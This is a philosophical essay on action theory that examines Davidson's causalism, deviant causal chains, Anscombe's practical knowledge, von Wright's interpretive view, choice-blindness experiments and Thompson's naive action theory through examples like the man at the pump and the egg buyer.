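In 1978 Harry Frankfurt argued that what makes a movement an action is that the person is guiding it while it happens, not what came before it, which is where causalists had looked. A person can guide something without interfering with it. A driver coasting downhill may be content with his speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is guiding the car as long as he is ready and able to intervene.

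Causalists can borrow the idea of guidance. Kieran Setiya, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires the agent's desire to cause her behaviour and then keep guiding it towards what she desires. The nervous climber fails this test because he couldn't have tightened his grip again if he had changed his mind halfway. With the superhero on hand, the climber could have stopped his fingers at any moment by intending to, so he seems to pass. Requiring that the guidance be the climber's own would be circular, because guidance was supposed to explain what makes a movement his own doing.

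A more ordinary example raises the same difficulty. A woman whose left arm is paralysed can push it along a chosen path with her right. She guides the left arm throughout, but its movement is only an effect of what she does with her right. We could exclude this case only by requiring that guidance be direct, which raises again the trouble with immediate causes.

### Why Davidson gave up

When he wrote his 1963 paper, Davidson believed he could describe "the right way" without going in a circle. By 1973 he had changed his mind. He wasn't sure the problem of the wild pigs had a solution, but the climber's problem seemed insurmountable to him, and he wrote that he despaired "of spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action.

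Davidson did not expect anyone to list every condition that excludes deviant chains, because he denied that there are strict laws of the mental. A complete list would give us a law about beliefs, desires and actions, under which a person performs an intentional action of a certain kind whenever those conditions hold. We would no longer need the word "cause" to state it. Davidson wrote that "unavoidable mention of causality is a cloak for ignorance", meaning that we say one thing caused another when we don't have the detailed law.

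Paul Churchland had proposed a law of roughly this sort. In simplified form, if someone wants a thing, believes that a certain action is the best way to get it, has no overriding want, and knows how to perform the action and is able to, then she performs it. This law has the same trouble with overriding wants as Davidson's remark about the acorn omelette. Davidson also objects that a person can meet all these conditions and still not act, because she never puts the want and the belief together.

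### Control in place of causes

Di Nucci draws the more radical conclusion that an action's causal history can't be all that makes it an action. We find the climber's case so convincing because he has lost control of his hands, which suggests that nothing counts as an action without control. Di Nucci therefore proposes to build a theory on Frankfurt's notion of guidance. He denies that an action's causes must be states of mind whose content matches it, but not that actions have causes or that guidance depends on causal mechanisms.

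Mele replies that guidance still involves such states. The coasting driver can only be satisfied with his speed if he has some desire or intention about how the car moves, and it is natural to say that he coasts because of it. Di Nucci answers that the driver may intend only to get home and have no intention to coast, so the state Mele needs is possible but not necessary. This answer seems too quick, because a driver who wants to get home and is content to let the car roll presumably believes that rolling is taking him there. The want and the belief form a primary reason for coasting, and a causalist can say that he leaves the controls alone because of them.

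Guidance also falls short of what Davidson asked for. It might show that Amelie's trip is something she does rather than something that happens to her, but she guides it equally well whether she is travelling to see Carol or to see Steve. To identify her operative reason, we would have to add what she is guiding the trip towards.

### An unfinished analysis

Even if no repair works, it doesn't follow that causalism is false. Keil mentions a parallel in theories of perception. The scene in front of someone might happen to make him hallucinate that very scene. His experience would match the scene and the scene would have caused it, but he would not be seeing it. It may be very hard to say what kind of causation seeing requires, but a person still can't see a tree unless it affects him.

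Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, makes a related distinction between holding that every explanation by reasons is causal and promising to reduce talk of goals to talk of causes. A causalist can hold the first view without promising the reduction, which Davidson never promised. Non-causalists such as George Wilson and Scott Sehon take deviant chains to show that causalists cannot carry out the reduction. In "Intending" (1978), Davidson called his account "incomplete and unsatisfactory" but still thought it worth having, because it explains acting with an intention in terms of beliefs, desires and actions, without mysterious acts of will.

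This defence invites the complaint, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that vagueness about "causation of the right kind" protects causalism unfairly. If we can say only that the right way is the way reasons cause actions when people act for them, then essential causalism explains very little. That weakens an inference to causalism as the best explanation, because an incomplete account is easier to beat.

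Barry argues that anyone who explains actions by goals, as his opponents do, also has to deal with deviance. In one of his examples, Robyn intends to wave her hand to scare her cat off a windowsill. The cat can be violent, and thinking about this makes Robyn's hand shake, which makes the cat jump down. In another, she does wave, but before the cat notices, the wave brings down a badly fitted ceiling fan, and the crash scares the cat away. Barry argues that Robyn's goal explains the result in both cases, but not in the right way.

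Barry is right about the ceiling fan. Robyn waved in order to move the cat, the cat moved, and every theory has to explain why she didn't move it intentionally. The shaking hand is different, and Barry concedes that it may not be a problem for Wilson or his fellow non-causalist Carl Ginet. Robyn's hand did not shake in order to move the cat, just as the climber's hands did not slip in order to relieve him of the weight. Non-causalists can therefore say at once what is wrong with the climber's case, which causalists have struggled to do for fifty years. But their answer relies on the words "in order to", and Davidson challenged them to say what makes it true that Amelie went to Chicago in order to see Carol.

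## The man at the pump: Anscombe and von Wright on the agent's own answer

A man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has contaminated the source with a slow poison, which nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The leaders of a great state live in the house with their families. The leaders are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has told the man all this and explained that better people will probably take power once the leaders are dead, and the man goes on pumping.

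Anscombe (1957) used this case in *Intention* to ask what the man is doing. He is moving his arm up and down, casting a shadow that looks like a face on a rockery, and making the pump click in a noticeable rhythm. He is also operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the people inside. Like Davidson after her, Anscombe thought that one action can have many descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. She had a practical interest in the point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she wrote the book because she thought President Truman's defenders, whom she had opposed, had failed to understand the nature of his actions.

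Anscombe finds the intentional descriptions by repeatedly asking "Why?" If we ask the man why he is moving his arm, he will say that he is operating the pump. He is operating the pump because he is replenishing the water supply, and he is doing that because he is poisoning the inhabitants. Each answer redescribes the same action and gives his intention in doing what he described before. The last answer gives the intention of the whole series. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that such questions can often continue into the future. The man might add that he wants better people in power, which is a hope rather than something he is already doing.

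The clicking has no place in this order. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* supposes that if we asked the man why he was tapping out that rhythm, he would say he hadn't realised he was. Anscombe says that such an answer refuses the question "Why?" application, which means that the action is not intentional under that description. Someone who knocks a cup off a table and says "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump" also gives no reason for acting, since she says only what made her do it. If the answer is "For no particular reason", the question still applies. Anscombe compares this to answering "None" when asked how much money I have in my pocket, which is a good answer to that question.

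A reason for acting need not be a further aim. A man may kill someone because that person killed his brother, or help someone out of friendship. Anscombe argued that the brother's death is a reason for the killing, and not just something that triggered it, because the killer sees the death as a harm and his own action as harm in return.

### Two men who know about the poison

Anscombe also imagines that the man knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping". On her account he is not poisoning the inhabitants intentionally, whatever we may think of him. Suppose he also hates the party chiefs. His case is then like Anna's on Monday, because he has a reason to poison them and is poisoning them, but pumps for a different reason. What makes it true that he is pumping for his wages, while the man in the original story is pumping to poison the inhabitants?

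Anscombe saw that a man's saying so can't be enough. On her test, someone does one thing in order to bring about another only if he would treat "But if you do that, it won't happen" as incompatible with his having that intention. Suppose we tell both men that the poison has lost its strength. The would-be poisoner can no longer be pumping in order to poison anyone, but the employee can go on pumping for his wages.

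The test works even when the agent has a backup reason, one that does not move him but would have if the operative reason had been absent. If the would-be poisoner also needs the money, he may well carry on pumping after hearing the news, but he will now be pumping for the money. The test depends on what he can still intend, not on whether he keeps pumping.

A causalist can accept all of this and say that the test works because it shows which of the man's reasons is causing him to pump. Anscombe needs a different explanation, and hers begins with the man's knowledge of what he is doing.

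### Practical knowledge

Anscombe called this practical knowledge, the knowledge a person has, not based on observation, of what she is intentionally doing and why. Someone opening a window does not watch her movements to see what they will bring about. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, borrows Anscombe's example of a man tapping his foot. An onlooker can't tell whether he is following some music or sending a message to the tenant downstairs, but the man can say which without looking at his foot. Anscombe insists that he knows what is actually happening, not only what he is trying to do.

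Anscombe illustrates what is peculiar about this knowledge with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If both lists have butter on them but the man has bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his list, while the man's is in what he did, and it would be absurd for the man to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list in that when it doesn't match what happens, the fault lies in the performance. Kietzmann mentions a related feature. If someone says that he is going to bed at midnight, pointing out that he never keeps such resolutions does not contradict him in the relevant way. To do that, we would have to say that we are going to stop him.

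The most puzzling mark is that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase Anscombe took from Thomas Aquinas. Kietzmann and Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, both take this to mean a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, rather than an efficient cause, which brings it about. Anscombe compares the agent to a man who directs the construction of a building he cannot see, purely by giving orders. If all goes well, he knows what the builders are doing without any report, because they are carrying out his plan. The plan also explains how their separate movements add up to building a house. Some philosophers, including Kieran Setiya and David Velleman, think practical knowledge must also help to bring the action about, which would take Anscombe's view closer to causalism.

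Kietzmann answers Davidson's challenge by proposing that an operative reason is the one that figures in the agent's practical knowledge. Amelie knows that she is travelling to Chicago to see Carol. She also knows that the trip would allow her to see Steve, but she does not know this as part of what she is doing. The proposal needs that qualification because on Monday Anna knows that she is annoying the man next door. She knows this the same way she would know that someone else's hoovering was annoying him, from what she has learned about the noise and about him.

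Kietzmann rejects the simpler view that an operative reason is one from which the agent reasoned before acting, because people often act for reasons without thinking first. Requiring only that the agent could have reasoned from it is too weak, because Amelie could also have reasoned from her wish to see Steve.

The proposal has an advantage with deviant causal chains. Singh explains that for Anscombe a reason is part of an action's structure, not a separate thing that has to be connected to the action in the right way. The climber didn't understand himself as letting go in order to be rid of the weight, so being rid of it was not his reason. Anscombe later wrote that whatever causal connection Davidson found between reason and action, we could still ask whether the person had acted for the sake of the end. However, Singh mentions Sarah Paul's argument that non-causalists also face a problem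 of "deviant formal causation".

A more basic worry starts from the fact that people can only know what is true. If Amelie knows that she is travelling to see Carol, it must be true that she is, and Davidson wanted to know what makes it true. Anscombe has to answer that Amelie's own understanding of the trip makes it true, much as the director's plan makes it true that his men are building a house. This answers the challenge, but it relies heavily on what the agent thinks.

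Kietzmann's answer leaves open whether reasons might also be causes. In her summary of *Intention*, Anscombe writes that "a motive is not a cause at all", and Singh takes her to be radically opposed to causalism. Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, argues that most recent philosophers have misread the passages that seem to commit her to this view. Kietzmann's answer could still be correct if Browne were right, because it conflicts with essential causalism but not with basic causalism.

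### The carbon copier

Davidson gave a counterexample to the view that people always know what they are intentionally doing. A man is writing heavily on a page, intending to produce ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know, and isn't very confident, that he is succeeding. But if he is producing ten legible copies, Davidson says, he is certainly doing it intentionally. Kietzmann thinks this example led analytic philosophers to more or less abandon the idea of practical knowledge for a time.

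Michael Thompson, who explains actions by the larger actions they belong to, replies that practical knowledge is about actions in progress. A person can be crossing the street even if a car hits her before she reaches the other side. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, sets out how Thompson and Will Small apply this to the carbon copier. Normally he could check the bottom sheet and write out some more if it was blank, so he is making ten copies all along, and can know that he is, even if his first attempt doesn't go through. If he has only one try, Thompson and Small admit that he doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. If he succeeds, he is lucky, like a lottery winner.

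Kirley objects that they have confused luck with surprise. A dancer who has mastered a difficult move may be so nervous at the recital that she expects to get it wrong. If she gets it right, she will be surprised, but she will have done it intentionally. In another case, a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up. He will probably win and won't be surprised if he does, but he doesn't win intentionally. The copier with one try is more like the dancer, because he has an ability he could use again.

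This seems right, and Kneer adds that some actions are in progress only if they are eventually completed. Someone who sets off from Dover and turns back after a few strokes was not swimming the Channel. It is hard to see how a swimmer who is halfway across can know that she is swimming the Channel if her swimming it depends on whether she will reach France.

So the carbon copier remains a problem for Anscombe's claim that people know what they are intentionally doing, but he is much less of a problem for Kietzmann's answer to Davidson. The copier may not know whether the bottom sheet is legible, but he knows that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies. Kneer describes a weaker view of Setiya's, on which the agent needs only to believe that he is doing something of this sort for the sake of his end. Kneer thinks such views concede too much, since Anscombe wanted the agent to know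 what is happening and not just what he is aiming at. But the agent's aim distinguishes one reason from another, and the copier has no doubt about his aim.

### Adrian's gift

One of Kietzmann's own examples is a serious difficulty for the proposal he draws from Anscombe. Adrian gives some money to his friend Betty, who is in financial trouble. He believes he is doing it to help her, but he is deceiving himself, and his real motive is to appear generous to himself and to others. If we ask him why he gave her the money, he will sincerely say that he wanted to help, so the proposal seems to give the wrong reason.

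A defender might say that Adrian doesn't know that he is giving the money to help Betty, because it isn't true. But if an agent's understanding of his action is what makes a reason operative, no other fact about his reason could make Adrian wrong. So the defender must either find something else that helps to make reasons operative or accept that Adrian gave the money to help Betty.

Singh thinks Anscombe would have to accept this. She discusses people who say "I don't know why I did it", and denies that they must have had "a reason, if only he knew it". She says the same of someone whom psychoanalysis later persuades to accept a reason. She allows that the action may have had a cause the person didn't know about. On this view, Adrian's wish to look generous might have caused his gift, but it wasn't his reason for giving.

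Davidson can give a more natural account. He thought that people who deceive themselves have divided minds, in which the beliefs and desires of one part conflict with those of another. Adrian's wish to help Betty rationalises his gift, but the wish that caused it belongs to another part of his mind. Causalism therefore treats Adrian in the same way as Amelie, without needing him to have any idea which wish moved him, and this counts in its favour.

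### Stockings, faces and jam

Adrian is imaginary, but psychologists have tested how well real people know why they do things. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none gave its position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

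Philosophers often cite this research to show that people don't know the reasons for which they act. Singh points out that this interpretation is disputed. One reason to doubt it is that the position of the stockings explains the shoppers' choice in the way that jealousy explains why Othello killed Desdemona, and isn't a consideration that anyone saw as favouring that pair. A shopper who said that she liked the knit may have believed that this pair had the best knit, and chosen it for that reason, without realising that its position had made it look better to her. The results are also compatible with her having thought of the knit only when someone asked.

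They also concern a group. Some shoppers would have chosen the right-most pair even if it had been placed elsewhere, and the numbers don't show which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, wanted a method that could catch individuals giving false reports. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

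In 354 such trials, participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46, or 13 per cent. Including the trials where they mentioned it afterwards, the total was no more than 26 per cent. Most simply explained the choice they had not made, and raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some must have been false, because they cited a feature that only the wrong face had, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman said that she chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations still fitted the original choice. Someone might, for instance, praise the smile of the woman they had chosen while holding a picture of one who looked solemn.

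Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants were just too polite to complain. The effect has also appeared outside the laboratory, with choices other than faces. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the contents of the containers before asking them to taste or smell their choice again. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people miss such changes even when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

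These striking results do not refute Anscombe, because her claim is about what people know while they are acting. A participant who points at a face knows that she is pointing at it, and that she is doing so to pick the one she finds more attractive. Nothing in the experiment suggests otherwise. The participant gives her false explanation later, while holding the wrong photograph, and it concerns what attracted her to the face rather than what she was doing when she pointed.

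The experiments do show that a sincere, confident and detailed explanation may be an invention, and that the person giving it may be unable to tell. That matters for anyone who relies on people's later accounts of their reasons (or on a language model's account of why it did something). Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical possibility, that people also invent their explanations of choices they really made, but they don't establish it. In an ordinary trial, a person who remembers what attracted her could easily say the same thing as a person who merely describes the photograph in front of her.

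Neither experiment shows a case like Adrian's, in which someone acts on one reason while sincerely believing that he is acting on another. The shoppers' choices depended on something that wasn't a reason, and the experiments with faces don't identify the reason for the original choice. The case against Anscombe here still rests on everyday experience of self-deception, which is fairly strong evidence because most of us know somebody like Adrian.

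### Von Wright's answer

Georg Henrik von Wright came to think that Adrian's own view of his gift is important but not final. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), he had held something close to Anscombe's account of practical knowledge and had explicitly set aside the problem of choosing between explanations that would each make sense of an action. He returned to the problem in later work, writing that "efficacious reasons are precisely those in whose light we understand the action".

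Kietzmann finds two standards in von Wright's account of such understanding. An explanation should agree with what the agent herself says, and it should fit what else we know about her character, opinions and other actions. The two usually agree, and the easiest way to find out why someone did something is to ask her. But they can conflict, as in Adrian's case. If he gives money to friends only when other people will hear about it, and sulks if nobody does, his friends can reasonably say that their explanation fits his life better than his own does.

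Von Wright calls it a "conversion" if they eventually convince him. In von Wright's view, Adrian has then arranged facts that were already available into a new picture of himself, and in doing so has created a new connection between his reasons and his gift. Von Wright denies that Adrian has discovered a causal connection that was there all along. The new picture is "more true" only in the sense that it fits more of the facts about Adrian's life and character. Adrian and his friends have reached an understanding, and von Wright holds that no further fact makes it correct. He even says, admitting that it is an exaggeration, that such an explanation is neither true nor false.

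Kietzmann supports this with how people decide between explanations. Engineers who want to know why a bridge collapsed look for causes by running tests and comparing possible factors. People who want to know why Adrian gave Betty the money try to tell a coherent story about him that he could accept. Causes play no part in that inquiry, so he thinks we can leave them out of the account.

The obvious objection is that von Wright gives up truth. Suppose Amelie is equally fond of Carol and Steve, tells nobody why she is going to Chicago, and dies on the way. Her life fits both explanations equally well, yet it seems clear that one could be right and the other wrong. Or suppose a persuasive therapist gets Adrian and all his friends to agree on a mistaken explanation. It is hard to see what the mistake could be on von Wright's account. And if a miser for once gives a beggar money out of kindness,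 the explanation that best fits his character will probably be wrong.

Von Wright could say that the correct explanation is the one that best fits *all* the facts about a person's life, whether or not anyone has put them together. This would deal with the case of the therapist, and perhaps that of the miser, if he took care that nobody saw him. It doesn't help with Amelie unless the facts include how she understood her trip while she was on it. If they do, von Wright is relying on practical knowledge again and can't also say that the agent's understanding is just one part of the story.

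Von Wright himself replies that causes and reasons belong to different levels of explanation. Events in the nerves and muscles explain why Adrian's hand moves, while reasons explain why he gives Betty the money. Von Wright doubts that the gift and the movement are the same event. He also argues that anyone looking for the neural causes of the movement as an action must already understand what action it is. The causal explanation therefore depends on the rational one and can't be what makes it true.

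Von Wright gives a good account of how we tell which reason someone acted on, but he has not shown that nothing more is involved in acting for that reason. We can recognise a disease without looking for its cause. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash and a fever without testing for the virus, and researchers had to recognise the disease before they could look for its cause, but the virus is still what makes it measles. Similarly, causes may make our answers about someone's reasons true, even though we don't look for causes when we ask why someone acted.

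### Davidson as an interpreter

Finally, Kietzmann argues that Davidson himself does not appeal to causes when he explains how people understand one another. Davidson imagined a "radical interpreter", who has to work out what a stranger means, believes and wants without already knowing any of these. The interpreter starts with the stranger's circumstances and uses her words and behaviour to tell which sentences she would prefer to be true. He then assigns meanings, beliefs and desires all at once, using a theory of truth for her language together with decision theory. Many assignments would fit the evidence, so he follows a principle of charity, assuming that she is mostly right and mostly rational by his own standards.

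This interpreter looks for the story that makes the best sense of an action, much as von Wright recommends, and never looks for its cause. Keil complains that Davidson picks the reason that gives the most plausible explanation and then "just calls it the cause", following the rule of thumb that the best reason is the strongest cause. Kietzmann concludes that the causal claim is an afterthought.

This is less damaging than it looks, because Davidson meant C2 as an account of what makes a reason operative, not of how to find it. But Keil's complaint still shows that the word "cause" adds little if we can identify the cause only by first deciding which reason was operative.

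Interpretation probably could not replace causes either. Even a charitable interpreter would probably have to ask Amelie which of her two reasons she acted on. Davidson assumes that people generally know their own minds, so he would normally believe her if she said she was going in order to see Carol. Anscombe and von Wright would believe her too, but only Davidson would add that her wish to see Carol had caused her to go.

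## The customer at the egg stand: explaining an action by a larger action

Anscombe's man at the pump answers "Why?" by mentioning something else he is doing, rather than something he wants. Michael Thompson built a theory of action around answers of this kind in *Life and Action* (2008), and Eric Wiland defended it in *Reasons* (2012). If somebody asks a cook why she is cracking eggs, the basic answer on their view is "I'm making an omelette". Her reason is this larger action, not a want or a belief, and it explains the cracking because cracking eggs is part of it.

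The smaller action can also be a means to the larger one without being part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* uses Candace Vogler's closely related theory to illustrate the difference. Someone who chops nuts for a salad is already making the salad, whereas buying the watercress is better described as a means to making it.

Thompson calls explanations of this kind naive, and he calls explanations that mention a want or an intention, such as Davidson's, sophisticated. The cook could equally well say "because I want to make an omelette", and she would seem to be giving the same answer, so the way people talk doesn't settle which kind is more basic. Most philosophers assume that the want explains the action and that "I'm making an omelette" is a casual way of reporting the want. Thompson thinks the naive explanation is more basic.

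### Doing and wanting

Thompson applies his point about crossing the street to the cook, who can be making an omelette even if she never finishes it. An action in progress can also be at a very early stage, and Anscombe had already denied any sharp difference between "I am doing it" and "I am going to do it" as answers to the question "Why?"

Thompson then imagines a society in which people explain actions only by other actions. One of them buys eggs on Monday and says "I'm buying eggs because I'm making an omelette", although she won't make it until Tuesday. If we ask whether she is making an omelette now, she has to say no, which is confusing. So these people start to say "I'm going to make an omelette", and then "I intend to" and "I want to" for still earlier stages. On this account, when she says "I want to make an omelette", she is reporting how far she has got with the omelette, not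 naming a state of mind that moves her to buy eggs. Thompson compares naive explanation to barter, which people can practise without money, whereas money makes sense only where people already exchange things.

Speaks (2009), in *Some objections to naive action theory*, asks why we couldn't just as well imagine a society that has only sophisticated explanations. The question seems fair, because Thompson's story shows that people could have talked about doing before they talked about wanting, but not that wanting is only an early stage of doing.

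Failed actions are a more direct problem. In *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, Speaks (2009) describes a man who fetches a knife to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, unaware that there is no jelly. Perhaps he isn't really making the sandwich, in which case his making it can't be why he fetched the knife. But he did fetch it for a reason, and it is natural to think that he would have had the same reason if there had been jelly. He wants the sandwich in both cases. Thompson replies that this argument proves too much. The knives might all have been dirty, so by the same reasoning nobody ever has a reason to fetch a knife, only to try to fetch one. As Speaks observes, this reply suggests that something is wrong with the argument but doesn't identify the mistake.

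Thompson's fuller answer is that wanting to do something and doing it are not so different, because in both cases the agent is on the way to a finished action. Kieran Setiya challenges this with the example of a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. If he is no longer walking home by the shortest route, that action can't explain his steps. If he still is, he is on the way to finishing something he can no longer finish, and it is hard to say what, other than his intention, directs his steps towards it.

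*Intention as action under development* (Russell, 2020) defends a view similar to Thompson's. It compares an intention to a tadpole, which is an early stage of a frog and not a separate thing that produces one. The comparison may help, since a tadpole with a fatal defect is still a tadpole. But a biologist can recognise a doomed tadpole by its anatomy, whereas nothing about the man's steps shows that they are part of the shortest route home.

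### A syllogism that ends in an action

Wiland thought that a larger action explains a smaller one by putting it in context. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* (2021), replies that we can also make sense of an action by putting it in the wrong context. For example, Amelie's trip makes perfect sense as part of a plan to see Steve. To meet Davidson's challenge, Thompson and Wiland need explanations that can be false.

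Fritts starts with the practical syllogism, a pattern of reasoning about what to do that goes back to Aristotle. Someone who reasons that sweet things are to be eaten and that this thing is sweet might conclude that she should eat it, or form an intention to eat it, or simply eat it. Philosophers disagree about which of these is the conclusion. Fritts takes it to be the eating, and Wiland (2020), in *In the beginning was the doing*, argues that if the conclusion is an action, one of the premises must be an action too. The cook's syllogism then looks like this:

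1. The larger activity: making omelettes for dinner.
2. A fact about means: cracking eggs is part of making omelettes.
3. The conclusion: she cracks the eggs.

The cook's reason is the activity in the first line, which explains the cracking because of how the three lines fit together. Fritts calls this a structural explanation. Similarly, we can explain why a square peg won't go into a round hole by their shapes, without following the movements of atoms. The explanation of the cracking would still hold if we changed the cook, the kitchen and whatever is happening in her brain, as long as the activity, the means and the action stayed the same. Fritts doesn't deny that the cracking has causes, but she denies that they explain it when we ask for the cook's reason.

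A desire therefore gives someone a reason only if it serves an activity she is engaged in. A woman who is trying to gain weight may want to skip dinner without seeing this as a reason to skip it. She may also book a root canal as part of looking after her teeth, without being aware of any desire. Davidson would find a pro attitude in both cases, since his term covers far more than felt desires. Fritts counts "pursuing pleasure" as an activity. If activities can be that broad, a woman who wants to skip dinner is presumably pursuing pleasure too, and the two views differ less than they first appear to.

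Bianchin (2015), in *Intentions and Intentionality*, objects that explanation by a larger process isn't unique to action. For example, a tree is leaning because it is falling down, and a missile is turning left because it is going to hit its target. He concludes that human behaviour is intentional because people represent their goals to themselves. Fritts can partly answer this, because she requires the agent to believe that the smaller action is a means to the larger activity, and trees have no beliefs. But a belief about means is one of the two parts of what Davidson called a primary reason, so her account avoids states of mind less fully than Thompson's does.

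### What explains the largest action?

Explaining actions by wider actions doesn't require an endless series. A cook may be cracking eggs because she is making an omelette, making the omelette because she is giving a dinner, and giving the dinner to cheer up a friend, but the series must end somewhere. *Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* (2011) points out that Thompson claims only that actions explain narrower actions, not that every action has a wider one to explain it.

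Fritts compares the problem to an old one about knowledge. If one belief is justified by another, and that one by another, the series must go on forever, form a circle, or stop at beliefs that need no further support. She rejects an endless series of activities because nobody can be engaged in infinitely many at once, and she finds it hard to imagine reasons that form a circle. So she prefers to say that a few activities, such as living a good life, are their own reasons. She adds that her account would hold even if some actions had no explanation, as when people do things for no particular reason.

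Thompson would not accept Fritts's argument against an endless series, because he thinks people do perform infinitely many actions at once. In his view, every intentional action explains some smaller intentional action. A girl who is walking to school is walking to the corner, and on the way to the corner she is walking to a point halfway there, and so on. He thinks this seems absurd only if we assume that people must have each action in mind beforehand. Fritts would do better to say that nobody has an endless series of larger and larger projects, which is surely true however finely we divide a walk.

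The regress is not a serious threat, since every kind of explanation stops somewhere. Davidson's stops too, because there may be no further reason why someone likes omelettes. Where the explanation stops matters more. If the cook makes an omelette just because she fancies one, Davidson can cite that desire, while Fritts has to say either that nothing explains the action or that it belongs to some very broad activity. Very broad activities don't help with Davidson's challenge, because Amelie's trip could be part of living a good life whether she goes to see Carol or to see Steve.

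### Three reasons to buy eggs

In Fritts's main example, a woman is buying eggs. She is making omelettes for dinner, planning an Easter egg hunt, and writing a philosophy paper that will need an experiment with eggs. She knows that buying eggs now would help with all three. Fritts calls these activities candidate reasons, and all are motivating reasons in the sense used here. But the experiment can wait. Suppose she is buying eggs only for the omelettes. Speaks put the difficulty to Thompson by asking what makes it true that someone is doing one thing *because* she is doing another, beyond the fact that she is doing both.

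Fritts answers that buying the eggs is partly constitutive of making omelettes and not of writing the paper. As she recognises, this doesn't explain what makes the purchase part of one activity and not the other. The outcome can't determine this, because if Anaya sets out to build a house and does it so badly that she ends up with a very large crate, she was still building a house.

To settle the matter, Fritts turns to counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. If the woman's partner phoned to say that he didn't want omelettes, she might put the eggs back. If a colleague asked about the experiment, she might say that she really should do it at some point this year. If she would be too embarrassed to say so, we can imagine a situation in which she isn't embarrassed. Fritts holds that facts like these make it true that she is buying eggs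 for the omelettes, without any need for causes. (Scott Sehon also uses counterfactuals, though he takes facts about people's goals to be basic.)

Sarah Paul objects that such counterfactuals might show which reason was operative without making it operative. We would also need to know why the counterfactuals are true, and Paul thinks causal processes explain this. Fritts replies that the best-known theories of counterfactuals don't mention causal laws. According to Robert Stalnaker, "If A, then B" is true when B is true in the possible world nearest to ours in which A is true, and nearness depends on the context in which someone says the sentence. David Lewis measured nearness by how well a world matches ours in its particular facts and how far it breaks our laws of nature.

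This doesn't fully answer Paul. A glass would shatter if someone dropped it, and a rubber ball wouldn't. Stalnaker and Lewis can tell us what that means, but we have to look at the glass and the ball to find out why it is true. Similarly, we can ask what about the woman would lead her to put the eggs back. A causalist will say that her wish for omelettes is moving her to buy the eggs.

### When a backup reason takes over

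Fritts herself raises a harder case, in which a customer goes to an egg stand because she is attracted to the person who runs it. She also plans to make omelettes, and she sincerely but wrongly believes that this is why she is going. The omelettes are her backup reason, since she would still have gone for the eggs if she had known the seller would be away. On the simplest counterfactual test, a reason is operative only if the person would not have acted without it. Seeing the seller fails this test, although it is the reason she goes.

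Fritts replies that we have imagined two changes instead of one. When we imagine the customer going even though the seller is away, we also imagine that the omelettes motivate her to go, which they actually don't. A situation in which the seller is away and the omelettes still don't motivate her is more like the actual one, and in that situation she stays at home. So, on Fritts's view, the test gives the right result after all.

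Capraru accepts this reply as far as it goes, but it has two weaknesses. First, suppose a football team has a substitute who would have come on if the goalkeeper had been injured. It would be strange to say that the nearest possibility is one in which the substitute stays on the bench and the goal is empty, on the ground that this changes less. Similarly, the omelettes become the customer's operative reason because the seller is away, so this isn't a separate change. Second, the reply assumes that the omelettes are not her operative reason in order to work out what she would have done, but what she would have done was supposed to make that true.

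Capraru offers a case in which the reply doesn't work even on its own terms. Every Thursday a supermarket sells avocados at a 30 per cent discount, and a shopper goes there to buy some. He is also running out of Greek yoghurt. That would have been reason enough to go, but he never thinks of it, because once he has decided to go for the avocados there is no point in deliberating further. If he had heard that the shop had cancelled the discount, he would have looked at his checklist, as he always does when he is unsure whether to go shopping. He would then have remembered the yoghurt and gone for that.

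The simple test fails here for the following reason:

1. The shopper goes only for the avocados.
2. If the test is correct, he would not have gone without the discount.
3. In the nearest situation without the discount, he has the same habits and the same empty yoghurt pot. So he checks his list and goes for the yoghurt.
4. So the test wrongly implies that he did not go for the avocados.

Fritts can't say that this involves a second change. The shopper already has the habit of checking his list, so a situation in which he hears the news and *doesn't* check it would be less like the actual one.

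The yoghurt fails the test as well, because he would have gone for the avocados even with a full fridge. So by this test he went for neither reason. When someone acts on two reasons at once, each sufficient, Fritts suggests imagining both absent. With neither the discount nor the need for yoghurt, the shopper would indeed have stayed at home. But suppose a second shopper goes for the avocados *and* the yoghurt, and would have gone for either. If we take away the avocados, the yoghurt, or both, the two shoppers do the same thing. So we can't tell that they acted on different reasons just by removing reasons and seeing whether they still go.

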